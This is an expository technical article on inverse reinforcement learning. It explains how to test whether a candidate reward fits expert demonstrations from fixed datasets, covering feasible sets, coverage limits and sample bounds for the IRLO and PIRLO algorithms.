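# Reward sanity checking in inverse reinforcement learning: testing whether a learned reward fits the demonstrations

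## Inverse reinforcement learning and the rewards that fit the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, the numerical score that the agent acts to maximise, from demonstrations of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly on it. Specifying the reward can be hard even for small tasks. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) give the example of a robot inserting a peg using only camera images, and they note that people walk and drive easily but would struggle to specify a reward for either. The reward recovered by IRL can help explain the demonstrator's choices. A planner can also optimise it in environments with no demonstrations, which is not possible with a copy of the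 behaviour alone.

However, demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, point out that infinitely many rewards can explain the same evidence, no matter how many demonstrations one collects. Anyone with a particular reward, such as a guess or the output of an IRL algorithm, therefore has reason to test it against the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, had already proposed such a test and named it a reward sanity check. It tests a candidate reward against a fixed dataset, with no chance to collect more data.

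### Decision problems, policies and returns

IRL researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). In the finite-horizon version, the agent acts for a fixed number of stages, $H$. At stage $h$, it takes an action $a$ in state $s$, receives the reward $r_h(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s'|s,a)$. These probabilities make up the transition model. The process is called "Markov" because they depend only on the present state, action and stage. An initial distribution gives the probability of starting in each state.

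A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state at every stage; a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state and stage. The return $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy earns on average from start to finish, and an optimal policy reaches the highest possible return, $J^*$. To compare single actions one needs the Q-function, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$ and then following $\pi$ to the end:

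$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_h=s,\;a_h=a\Big].$$

A problem with two stages and two actions is enough to show all of this. In the start state, the expert (the agent whose behaviour we observe) takes action $a$, which gives a reward of 0, while the alternative $b$ gives $x$. At the second stage, the agent is either in state $G$, with a reward of 1, or in state $L$, with a reward of 0, and no further choice affects the total reward.

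| Action in the start state | Reward at once | Chance of $G$ | Chance of $L$ | Expected total (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (the expert's) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| $b$ | $x$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | $x+0.4$ |

The expert's choice is optimal exactly when $0.8\ge x+0.4$, that is, when $x\le 0.4$. With $x=0.3$, action $b$ gives a larger immediate reward, but the expert is still right to decline it. With $x=0.5$, the expert passes up 0.9 for 0.8, so an optimal expert cannot be maximising that reward. At $x=0.4$, the two actions tie, which still counts as a fit.

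An IRL problem specifies the states, the actions, the transition model and the expert's policy, but not the reward. The task is to find a reward under which that policy is optimal. Optimality is an assumption about the expert, and researchers have tried others, for example that the expert picks better actions more often without always picking the best. Lazzati and colleagues stress in the 2025 paper that each assumption leads to different rewards for the same behaviour, so whether a reward fits the demonstrations depends on the assumption used.

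### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used "degeneracy" for the problem that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, since it makes every policy optimal. In the two-action example, $x$ can be 0.4, 0 or $-1000$. If the value $g$ of state $G$ is also unknown, the condition becomes $x\le 0.4g$, a single inequality in two unknowns.

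More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward stays unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. This is because watching the expert take $a$ shows that $a$ is best, but not how much worse $b$ is.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, turned this into a formula for every reward that fits. They worked with discounted problems, in which later rewards count for less, but the formula carries over to a finite horizon:

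$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-\zeta_h(s,a).$$

Here $V$ is any function of state and stage that is zero after the last stage, and $\zeta$ is any penalty that is zero on the expert's actions and nonnegative on all others. The terms in $V$ are a form of reward shaping, which moves reward between stages without changing which policy is optimal. The penalty $\zeta$ is how far an action falls short of the expert's. In the example, let $V$ be 0.8 in the start state, 1 in $G$ and 0 in $L$. The formula gives $0.8-0.8=0$ for action $a$ and $0.8-0.4-\zeta=0.4-\zeta$ for action $b$. Since $\zeta$ can be any nonnegative number, this is again the condition $x\le 0.4$.

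Some of this freedom is harmless, since rescaling the reward or adding a shaping term never alters the optimal policy, as Gleave and Toyer observe. Other differences do alter it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached, and these cause problems when the reward is used in a new environment. For example, the rewards with $x=0$ and $x=0.3$ fit the original demonstrations equally well. Suppose that in a new environment $b$ leads to $G$ with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. The better action is still $a$ under $x=0$, by 0.8 to 0.7, but it is $b$ under $x=0.3$, by 1.0 to 0.8.

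### Rules for picking one reward

For most of the field's history, researchers dealt with the ambiguity by adding a rule that selects a single reward. Ng and Russell looked for the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones, using a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. Martin's lecture slides describe the rule as widening the gap between the best and second-best action while preferring small rewards. A preference like this, or a cap on rewards, is necessary because the gap in the example is $0.4-x$, which grows without limit as $x$ falls. Maximising the gap alone pushes $x$ to whatever lower limit the user sets.

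In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) express the reward as a weighted sum of features and look for the smallest weights under which the demonstrated policy beats every other policy by a margin that grows with how far the other policy departs from the demonstration. The method allows violations but penalizes them. If we ignore that allowance, keep $G$ at 1 and count taking $b$ as a departure of size 1, then 0.8 must exceed $x+0.4$ by at least 1. So $x\le -0.6$, and the weight smallest in magnitude is $x=-0.6$. This value comes from the chosen size of the departure, and nothing in the expert's behaviour favours it over $0.3$.

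Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the margin method works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which often happens with imperfect demonstrators. Their method considers the probability distributions over whole paths that match the average features of the demonstrations, and selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes as little else as possible. When each action has only one possible outcome, paths with equal reward are equally probable, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

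They tried the rule on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under their model shared 78.79 per cent of its distance with the route actually driven, against 75.29 per cent for the margin method. This is good evidence that the model predicts routes, but weaker evidence that the reward describes what the drivers were maximising. Only 52.98 per cent of the test routes matched the model's preferred route over at least nine tenths of their distance, so by the strict standard of optimality many real trips did not fit the learned reward. Metelli and colleagues remark that how to evaluate IRL algorithms is still largely an open question. Experimenters had mostly judged a reward by the performance of the policy it produced, and theorists had mostly assumed that only one reward was possible.

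Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, propose a new rule for choosing which policy to deploy when the rewards that fit the demonstrations favor different policies in a new environment. Another remedy is to gather more informative demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner selects the transition models under which it observes the expert. A simplified version for the two-action example is to raise the probability that $b$ leads to $G$ step by step until an optimal expert switches from $a$ to $b$. If the switch comes at 0.6, then $x+0.6=0.8$, so $x$ must be 0.2. This requires an expert who will demonstrate again on request in altered environments, and often there is no such expert.

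### The feasible set, in two versions

Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the feasible set, which is the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) explains that this allows the choice of a single reward to be postponed. For a sanity check, one can then test whether a learned reward fits the demonstrations by checking whether it belongs to the set.

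The set has two definitions, and they differ in what they demand of the expert in places where the expert never goes. The 2021 definition requires the expert's action to be the best one in every state. For a finite horizon and a deterministic expert policy $\pi^E$, a reward belongs to the set when

$$Q_h^{\pi^E}\big(s,\pi_h^E(s)\big)\;\ge\;Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s,\text{ action } a\text{ and stage } h.$$

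Lazzati and colleagues (2024) require only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible return from the start:

$$J(\pi^E)=J^*.$$

The definitions agree in the two-action example because the expert reaches both $G$ and $L$. To separate them, suppose for now that $b$ leads with probability 0.6 to a third state $M$ instead of $L$. In $M$ the agent chooses between an action $c$ that pays 0 and an action $d$ that pays 0.1. Let $x$ be 0, and suppose the expert's full policy chooses $c$ in $M$. The reward fails the first definition because $d$ beats $c$ in $M$. It passes the second because going through $b$ earns at most $0.4+0.6\times 0.1=0.46$, well below 0.8.

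The unvisited state still matters under the second definition. If $d$ paid 1, the route through $b$ would be worth 1.0, the expert would no longer earn the maximum, and the reward would fail. The second definition leaves out only what the expert would choose in $M$. Any reward that satisfies the first definition also satisfies the second, and the two sets of rewards are the same when the expert visits every state at every stage.

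The choice between the two definitions matters a great deal for a fixed dataset. The expert in the altered example never enters $M$, so no number of recordings will show whether the expert would play $c$ or $d$ there, and the answer under the first definition depends on that. Metelli and colleagues could accept this requirement because they assumed a learner who can query the expert in any state, which is impossible with only old recordings. The second definition needs the expert's actions only in the states that the expert reaches, and recordings can supply those. It also loses little for someone who wants to train a policy from the same starting point, since a policy that follows the expert never reaches the other states. It still depends on the transition model for actions that the expert avoids, and the expert's recordings don't help with that.

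### Two datasets and the meaning of 1 − δ

Lazzati and colleagues therefore work with two datasets. The first contains the expert's trajectories, each a record of the states and actions from the first stage to the last, and they use it to estimate where the expert goes and what it does there. The second contains trajectories of a behavioural policy, which may try actions that the expert does not take, and they use it to estimate the transition model. To simplify the analysis, they also assume that the behavioural policy sometimes takes the expert's action wherever the expert goes, though pooling the two datasets avoids this assumption. In the two-action example, the expert's dataset would show $a$ every time, followed by $G$ in about four cases out of five, but it would not show where $b$ leads. Data from a behavioural policy that chooses between the actions by coin toss would show this.

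Behavioural data give only approximate probabilities, because the outcomes in any finite dataset depend partly on chance. Suppose the data contain ten tries of $b$. On average four lead to $G$, but about one time in six, six or more will. An analyst who sees six and treats the estimate of 0.6 as the true probability will set the limit on $x$ at $0.8-0.6=0.2$, even with the right figure for $a$, and will wrongly reject a reward with $x=0.3$.

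A verdict therefore comes with a confidence level, which researchers write as "with probability at least $1-\delta$". The user picks $\delta$ in advance, for instance 0.05. If many people then each collected a fresh dataset of the same kind and ran the procedure, its claims would be correct for at least 95 in 100 of them. This does not mean that a given reward has a 95 per cent chance of fitting, because whether it fits is fixed and only the data are random. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) state their guarantee for whole sets of rewards at once, so a user can test any number of candidates on one dataset without the risk of error growing with the number of candidates. The confidence level accounts only for chance in sampling, so a small $\delta$ offers no protection if the expert was not optimal.

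We are given a candidate reward, such as the two-action reward with $x=0.3$, along with the two datasets and a value of $\delta$. We don't know the true probabilities, 0.8 and 0.4. The task is to decide whether the reward belongs to the feasible set, with a chance of error no greater than $\delta$, or to report that the data are insufficient to decide.

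## When data can settle whether a reward fits

More data do not always help settle whether a candidate reward fits. Whether they help depends on why two rewards are "indistinguishable", a term that covers three easily confused cases in IRL. The two rewards may predict the same behaviour, the data may never cover the transitions that matter, or the data may cover them but be too few.

### Same behaviour, missing coverage and sampling noise

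In the two-action example, an optimal expert takes $a$ whether $x=0$ or $x=0.3$, so its behaviour cannot show which of the two rewards it has. Experts who choose noisily pose a similar problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that no estimator can separate two rewards that generate the same distribution of data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for one model of noisy choice, that behaviour determines a reward only up to shaping terms and changes on events of probability zero.

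None of this prevents a sanity check. The check takes one reward at a time and tests whether the expert's behaviour is optimal under it, so a reward that fits can pass even when others fit equally well. Given enough data on both actions, $x=0$ and $x=0.3$ both pass, while $x=0.5$ fails.

Separating $x=0$ from $x=0.3$ requires a different experiment rather than more data from the same one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides the causes of the ambiguity into representational and experimental ones, and argues that the representational ones are superficial. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choice in any environment. The difference between $x=0$ and $x=0.3$ is experimental, because a change of environment can reveal it. The paper gives an algorithm for a learner that can observe the expert in any environment it chooses. The number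 of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error.

Missing coverage is a different problem, and it does affect the check. Coverage is the set of state-action-stage triples that the behavioural policy visits with positive probability. A candidate reward specifies the reward for every action, including actions that nobody has tried, but it does not specify where those actions lead. Checking whether $a$ is the best choice in the start state therefore requires the probability that $b$ leads to $G$. If the behavioural policy never takes $b$, the triple of the start state, action $b$ and stage 1 lies outside coverage, and the data contain no information about this probability. Lazzati and colleagues stress that samples of such triples will not appear "even in the limit of infinite samples".

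If the behavioural policy does take $b$, sampling noise is the only obstacle, and more data reduce it. For $x=0.3$, $b$ is the better action if it leads to $G$ more than half the time, since $0.3+0.5=0.8$. Ten tries of $b$ give the wrong answer about one time in six, but a hundred tries do so less than one time in fifty. The exception is a reward exactly on the boundary. At $x=0.4$ the two actions tie, so no finite number of tries can rule out that $b$ is very slightly better.

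An analyst who finds no $b$ in a dataset cannot tell from the records alone whether the policy never takes $b$ or just takes it rarely. A policy that takes $b$ once in a hundred times has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out of 100 trajectories. More data would eventually show $b$ if the policy takes it rarely, but would not help if the policy never takes it. To know which is the case, the analyst has to know something about how the data were produced.

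Lazzati and colleagues (2024) mention rewards that "we cannot discriminate with the given confidence", meaning rewards whose fit remains unknown because of missing coverage or sampling noise. The phrase does not refer to pairs like $x=0$ and $x=0.3$, which both fit.

### Two environments that produce the same data

No algorithm can make up for missing coverage. For example, two environments might differ only in the probability that $b$ leads to $G$, which is 0.4 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2. A reward fits when $x\le 0.4$ in environment 1 and when $x\le 0.1$ in environment 2, so the reward with $x=0.3$ fits only in environment 1. If the behavioural policy always takes $a$, every possible dataset has the same probability in both environments, because $b$ is never taken.

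A procedure that must answer either "fits" or "does not fit" can use only the data and perhaps some random numbers, so it answers "fits" with the same probability $u$ in both environments. It is wrong with probability $1-u$ in environment 1 and with probability $u$ in environment 2. These probabilities add up to 1, so the procedure is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the environments, however large the dataset is. The only way to keep the risk of error low in both environments is to allow a third answer, that the data cannot settle the matter.

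Lazzati and colleagues prove a more general version, about estimating the whole feasible set. They make the learner's task as easy as possible by supplying the expert's policy in every state and the states that the expert reaches, so that only the transition model is left to learn. They call a set learnable if, for some measure of distance between sets, there is an algorithm that gets within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of it with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a finite amount of data. The proof has four steps:

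1. Take an uncovered triple $(s,a,h)$, where $a$ is not the expert's action, and build two transition models that differ at this triple and nowhere else. The behavioural policy generates the same distribution of trajectories under both.
2. The two feasible sets differ. For a reward to fit, $Q_h(s,a)$ must not exceed the Q-value of the expert's action in $s$. The Q-value of the expert's action is the same under both models, but $Q_h(s,a)$ depends on where $a$ leads. Some reward therefore meets the condition under one model and breaks it under the other.
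3. Let $c$ be the distance between the two feasible sets. No estimate can be closer than $c/2$ to both. In the example, the limits on $x$ are 0.4 and 0.1, and no single number is less than 0.15 away from each.
4. Suppose an algorithm could learn the feasible set, and choose $\epsilon$ below $c/2$ and $\delta$ below one half. In environment 1 the algorithm must land near the first set more than half the time, and in environment 2 it must land near the second set more than half the time. Since the data have the same distribution in both, it must do both of these things in environment 1. But the two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

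(The authors allow distances that satisfy only a relaxed triangle inequality. This replaces $c/2$ with a smaller number and leaves the rest of the argument as it is.)

Under the 2021 definition of the feasible set, which requires the expert's action to be best in every state, any uncovered triple makes the set unlearnable. Lazzati and colleagues' definition only requires the expert to earn the highest possible return. Under their definition, a gap in coverage makes the set unlearnable only if some policy can reach a state at a stage where the behavioural policy never visits it. They give the example of a state in which the process never starts. The data will never include this state at stage 1, but this gap is harmless because it doesn't affect any policy's return.

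This added condition is stricter than necessary. The data in the two-action example include both $G$ and $L$, so no reachable state is missing, but the argument with two environments still works. It is enough that an untried action is available in a reachable state, with at least one stage still to come.

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed dataset, has a related but milder problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the data don't include a state that the optimal policy would visit, they contain no information about what to do there. Good coverage of the optimal policy's path solves this problem. In a sanity check, the expert's demonstrations already cover that path, but this isn't enough, because calling the expert optimal is a claim about every alternative the expert turned down.

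### The sub-feasible and super-feasible sets

Since incomplete data may not determine the feasible set, Lazzati and colleagues replace it with two sets that the data can determine. Write $p'\equiv p$ when a transition model $p'$ agrees with the true model $p$ on every covered triple, and let $\mathcal{R}_{p'}$ be the feasible set that would result if $p'$ were the true model. The sub-feasible set $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ and the super-feasible set $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$ are

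$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'\equiv p}\mathcal{R}_{p'},\qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup}=\bigcup_{p'\equiv p}\mathcal{R}_{p'}.$$

The difference between them is a difference of quantifiers:

$$r\in\mathcal{R}^{\cap}\iff \forall\,p'\equiv p:\; J(\pi^E;p',r)=J^*(p',r),$$

$$r\in\mathcal{R}^{\cup}\iff \exists\,p'\equiv p:\; J(\pi^E;p',r)=J^*(p',r).$$

A reward in the sub-feasible set fits wherever the untried actions may lead. A reward outside the super-feasible set does not fit wherever they may lead. The true model is one of the models $p'$, so the feasible set always lies between the two:

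$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap}\subseteq\mathcal{R}_{p}\subseteq\mathcal{R}^{\cup}.$$

If the data cover every triple, $p$ is the only model left and the three sets are the same.

Suppose we have unlimited data on $a$ in the two-action example, but nobody has ever tried $b$. We know that $a$ is worth exactly 0.8, but the chance $q$ that $b$ leads to $G$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The reward fits when $x+q\le 0.8$. If $x\le -0.2$, it fits even when $b$ always leads to $G$, so it fits under every model and is surely feasible. If $x>0.8$, it doesn't fit even when $b$ never leads to $G$, so it fits under no model and is surely infeasible. For $-0.2<x\le 0.8$, whether the reward fits depends on $q$, so the data leave the question unsettled.

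The reward with $x=0.3$ fits and the one with $x=0.5$ does not, but these data cannot settle either case. Counting unsettled rewards as failures would therefore wrongly reject the first, and counting them as passes would wrongly accept the second.

The same calculation works in larger problems when the covered transitions are known exactly. One assumes that each untried action leads to the most valuable next state when testing for the sub-feasible set, and to the least valuable when testing for the super-feasible set. The unsettled range for an untried action's immediate reward is as wide as the gap between these two values, which is $1-0=1$ in the example. The gap can be much larger when many stages remain. If ten stages remain and each gives a reward between 0 and 1, the gap can be as wide as 10, and only very high or very low immediate rewards fall outside the unsettled range.

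Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can narrow the range, because the two sets are the tightest bounds that anyone can learn from the data. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some procedure learns a larger inner set, which contains a reward $r$ from outside $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$. By the definition of $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$, there is a model $p'$ that agrees with $p$ on all covered triples and under which $r$ does not fit. If $p'$ were the true model, the data would have the same distribution, so the procedure would wrongly include $r$ just as often. For example, a procedure that confirms $x=-0.1$ is wrong if $b$ always leads to $G$, because $b$ is then worth 0.9.

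The reverse argument applies to the outer set. Any smaller set would leave out some reward that fits under a possible model. For example, rejecting $x=0.7$ would be a mistake if $b$ leads to $G$ only one time in twenty, because $b$ is then worth 0.75 and the expert is right to prefer $a$.

These bounds are the best possible only for an analyst who uses the data alone and wants a guarantee that holds in every environment. An analyst who knows from another source that $b$ leads to $G$ at most half the time can discard the models with $q$ above 0.5 and then confirm every reward with $x\le 0.3$, though this confirmation depends on the outside knowledge being correct.

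Lazzati and colleagues also work out the inner set for the 2021 definition of the feasible set, but it is almost useless. Where the data never show the expert, the expert's action is unknown, so a reward can be surely feasible only if all actions tie there. They must tie whichever states they might lead to, so all the next states must have equal value. If the behavioural policy misses at least one state at every stage, then from the second stage on, every surely feasible reward assigns the same number to the expert's action in every state. Such a reward cannot make arriving in $G$ better than arriving in $L$. Under the 2024 definition, the reward that is 1 in $G$ and 0 in $L$ is surely feasible as long as $x$ is at most $-0.2$.

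### What the expert's data alone can confirm

Many applications have recordings of the expert and nothing else. If the expert is deterministic, its recordings show one action in each state and stage that it reaches, and every other action is untried. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in this case every surely feasible reward pays the expert's action at least as much as any other action in the same state and stage:

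$$r_h\big(s,\pi^E_h(s)\big)\ge r_h(s,a)\quad\text{for every action }a,\text{ wherever the expert goes.}$$

The proof takes the least favourable case, in which the untried action $a$ leads straight to the best next state. Let $V^*_{h+1}(s')$ be the highest expected total from state $s'$ onward under that transition model, and write $a^E$ for the expert's action. The reward fits only if

$$r_h(s,a)\le r_h(s,a^E)+\Big[\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a^E)\,V^*_{h+1}(s')-\max_{s'}V^*_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

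The bracket is an average minus a maximum, so it is never positive, and the result follows. In the example, the bracket is $0.8-1=-0.2$. The condition in the proposition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A reward function with $x=-0.1$ gives a higher reward for $a$ than for $b$ but is still unsettled. The reward for the expert's action must be higher by a margin that reflects how far that action's outcomes fall short of the best possible one.

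The result removes much of the reason for using IRL. An expert often gives up an immediate gain for a later one, and a reward function can express this where a copy of the behaviour cannot. With $x=0.3$, the expert turns down 0.3 now for a better chance of reaching $G$. The expert's data alone cannot confirm any explanation of this kind, because $b$ might lead to $G$ every time. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL comes closer to behavioural cloning (training a policy to copy the expert's action in each state) and shares its limitations.

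The two are still not the same, because the proposition restricts the immediate rewards of actions but lets states differ in value. In an environment where $a$ leads to $G$ half the time and $b$ always does, a planner using the surely feasible reward with $x=-0.2$ prefers $b$, by 0.8 to 0.5, while a copy of the expert would still take $a$. The expert's data also rule out any $x$ above 0.8, because $b$ would then beat $a$ even if $b$ always led to $L$.

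At the other extreme is a reward for pure copying. Lazzati and colleagues observe that a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and $-1$ for all others makes the expert optimal whatever policy collected the data. Missing transitions can't change this, because any departure from the expert's behaviour receives a negative reward and no action receives a positive one.

A new demonstrator can sometimes rule out a similar reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers a reward that assigns the same positive value to every state-action pair that earlier demonstrators visited and zero to all others. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward. A new demonstrator who spends a fraction $\alpha$ of the time on unvisited pairs falls short of the maximum by $\alpha$ divided by the number of old pairs. If we know that the new demonstrator is closer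 to optimal than that, we can rule out the reward. A behavioural policy in the sense of Lazzati and colleagues cannot rule out rewards this way, because nobody assumes that it is meant to maximise the expert's reward, and its data only provide information about where actions lead.

### What data on other actions restore

Knowing where actions lead is enough to lift the restriction. Suppose we know the transitions of an action that the expert avoids, and they differ from those of the expert's action. Lazzati and colleagues prove that there is then a surely feasible reward that pays the avoided action more. The example shows why. If $G$ is worth $g$, $L$ is worth $\ell$, and $b$ leads to $G$ with a known probability $q$, the reward fits exactly when

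$$x\le(0.8-q)(g-\ell).$$

With $q=0.4$, $g=1$ and $\ell=0$, the limit is 0.4, so $x=0.3$ is now certain to be feasible. A value of $q=0.9$ would be enough to make $L$ the better state. With $g=0$ and $\ell=1$, the limit is 0.1, and $b$ can again yield more than $a$.

The condition that the transitions differ is necessary. If $b$ also led to $G$ with probability 0.8, the right-hand side would be zero for every $g$ and $\ell$. Two actions with the same transition probabilities can differ only in immediate reward, so the one an optimal expert chooses must have an immediate reward at least as high as the other's. The same holds for any two actions at the last stage, because no later rewards follow.

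Partial knowledge of $b$ also helps, but it can help more with confirming a reward than with rejecting it, or vice versa. The table again uses the reward that is 1 in $G$ and 0 in $L$, and assumes that $a$ is known exactly.

| What we know about the chance that $b$ leads to $G$ | Surely feasible | Unsettled | Surely infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $x\le -0.2$ | $-0.2<x\le 0.8$ | $x>0.8$ |
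| It is at most 0.5 | $x\le 0.3$ | $0.3<x\le 0.8$ | $x>0.8$ |
| It is between 0.3 and 0.5 | $x\le 0.3$ | $0.3<x\le 0.5$ | $x>0.5$ |
| It is exactly 0.4 | $x\le 0.4$ | None | $x>0.4$ |

An upper limit on the chance of $G$ lets us confirm more rewards, and a lower limit lets us reject more. Finite data on $b$ give a range like the one in the third row, at a stated confidence. Knowing that the chance is no more than 0.5 is enough to settle $x=0.3$.

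To obtain such data, somebody has to take the actions that the expert avoids, which can be expensive or unsafe. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a driving company that cannot put a potentially unsafe controller on the road just to collect better data. But the behavioural policy can be poor. Recordings of learners or of people with other goals will do, provided that they act in the same environment and sometimes take the actions that the expert avoids.

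## How much data the verdicts require

A larger dataset leaves fewer rewards undecided. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) work out how fast for two algorithms. IRLO treats the transition probabilities estimated from the data as exact, while PIRLO allows for every model in a confidence set around them, which contains the transition models that remain plausible at the chosen confidence level. PIRLO certifies a reward inside its estimate of the sub-feasible set (the inner set), rejects one outside its estimate of the super-feasible set (the outer set), and leaves the rest undecided.

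### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems give a number of trajectories that is enough for the estimated inner and outer sets both to lie within distance $\epsilon$ of the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Without this accuracy requirement, a checker could avoid every mistake by using an empty inner set and an outer set containing every reward, which would leave every reward undecided.

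The distance between two sets of rewards is the Hausdorff distance. For each reward in the first set, find the closest reward in the second, and note the largest gap that this produces. Then do the same starting from the second set, and keep the larger of the two numbers:

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R},\widehat{\mathcal{R}})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\inf_{\hat r\in\widehat{\mathcal{R}}}d(r,\hat r),\;\sup_{\hat r\in\widehat{\mathcal{R}}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal{R}}d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

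The distance $d(r,\hat r)$ between two single rewards averages their difference over actions, weighted by how often the behavioural policy takes them, and adds the largest difference outside coverage. It sums these over the stages and divides by the largest absolute value in either reward, so multiplying both rewards by ten does not change the distance. It lies between 0 and $2H$. A stricter version, $d_\infty$, uses the largest difference at each stage, however rarely the policy visits the action concerned. A planner who optimises $\hat r$ instead of $r$ loses at most $2d_\infty$ times the largest absolute value in either reward.

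In the two-action example, suppose only $x$ may vary and PIRLO certifies $x\le 0.2$, while the true limit is 0.4. The feasible reward farthest from the certified ones is $x=0.4$, and the nearest certified reward to it is $x=0.2$, so the Hausdorff distance based on $d_\infty$ is 0.2. Under $d$ it is 0.1 if the behavioural policy takes $b$ half the time. The distance in the other direction, from the certified rewards to the feasible set, is zero because every certified reward is feasible.

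### Why a small ε does not guarantee a verdict

A small distance means that a feasible reward has a certified reward nearby, but the feasible reward may not be certified itself. If PIRLO certifies everything up to $x=0.39$, the distance is only 0.01 under $d_\infty$, but $x=0.395$ is still undecided. At any fixed sample size, the undecided range has some width, so some rewards near the boundary always fall into it.

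The guarantee is more useful for rejecting rewards than for certifying them. Every reward in the estimated outer set lies within $\epsilon$ of the super-feasible set, so PIRLO must reject any reward farther away than that. The guarantee doesn't similarly establish which rewards PIRLO must certify, because a set can be close to another and still have gaps. For example, the multiples of 0.01 come within 0.005 of every number between 0 and 1 but leave out almost all of them. PIRLO's inner set has no such gaps in $x$, but this follows from how PIRLO builds the set, not from the guarantee.

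Even with a small $\epsilon$, IRLO can give wrong verdicts. For example, if it estimated the limit as 0.41, it would pass the reward with $x=0.405$, which does not fit the demonstrations. PIRLO also guarantees that its errors leave rewards undecided rather than produce wrong verdicts.

### The bounds for IRLO and PIRLO

The two bounds share most of their terms. The table omits constants and minor logarithmic factors. In it, $K$ stands for $\ln\frac1\delta\,(\ln\frac1\delta+S_{\max})$, where $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states that the behavioural policy reaches at any one stage. $Z$ is the number of covered triples. $\rho_b$ is how often the behavioural policy visits its rarest covered triple, $\rho_{bE}$ is how often it visits the rarest triple on the expert's path, and $\rho_E$ is how often the expert visits its own rarest triple.

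| What the data are for | IRLO | PIRLO |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural data: estimating the transition model | $H^3ZK/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3ZK/\epsilon^2$ |
| Behavioural data: allowing for the whole confidence set | None | $H^6K/(\rho_{bE}\,\epsilon^2)$ |
| Behavioural data: seeing every covered triple once | $\ln\frac1\delta\big/\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_b}$ | $\ln\frac1\delta\big/\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_b}$ |
| Expert data: seeing every state the expert visits | $\ln\frac1\delta\big/\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_E}$ | $\ln\frac1\delta\big/\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_E}$ |

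The number of behavioural trajectories is the sum of the first three rows. $Z$ can be as large as the number of states times actions times stages, so the first row can grow with $H^4$.

A policy that tries few actions has a small $Z$ and so a low bound. If the expert's recordings serve as the behavioural data, IRLO's bound does not depend on the number of actions. But a small $\epsilon$ does not make up for poor coverage. If nobody tries $b$, unlimited data reduce $\epsilon$ to zero but still leave every $x$ between $-0.2$ and $0.8$ unsettled.

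PIRLO's extra term comes from how cautiously it certifies a reward. It values the expert's action under the least favourable model in the confidence set and the alternative under the most favourable one. An error in one action's transition probabilities can change a value by up to $H$ times the largest reward. Such errors add up over as many as $H$ later stages, and the distance between rewards then sums over $H$ stages. The proof therefore includes a term of $8H^3$ times the largest radius on the expert's path, where the radius is the error that PIRLO allows in one action's transition probabilities. The radius shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits, so bringing this term below $\epsilon$ takes visits in proportion to $H^6/\epsilon^2$. Dividing by $\rho_{bE}$ converts visits into trajectories. IRLO avoids this term because it uses a single estimated model, in which small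 changes to the rewards can offset the errors at each stage.

With 400 stages, $H^6$ is about $4\times10^{15}$. This is partly due to scale, since the distance can then be as large as 800. But even with an $\epsilon$ of 8, one per cent of that maximum, $H^6/\epsilon^2$ is about $6\times10^{13}$, which is more trajectories than anyone has.

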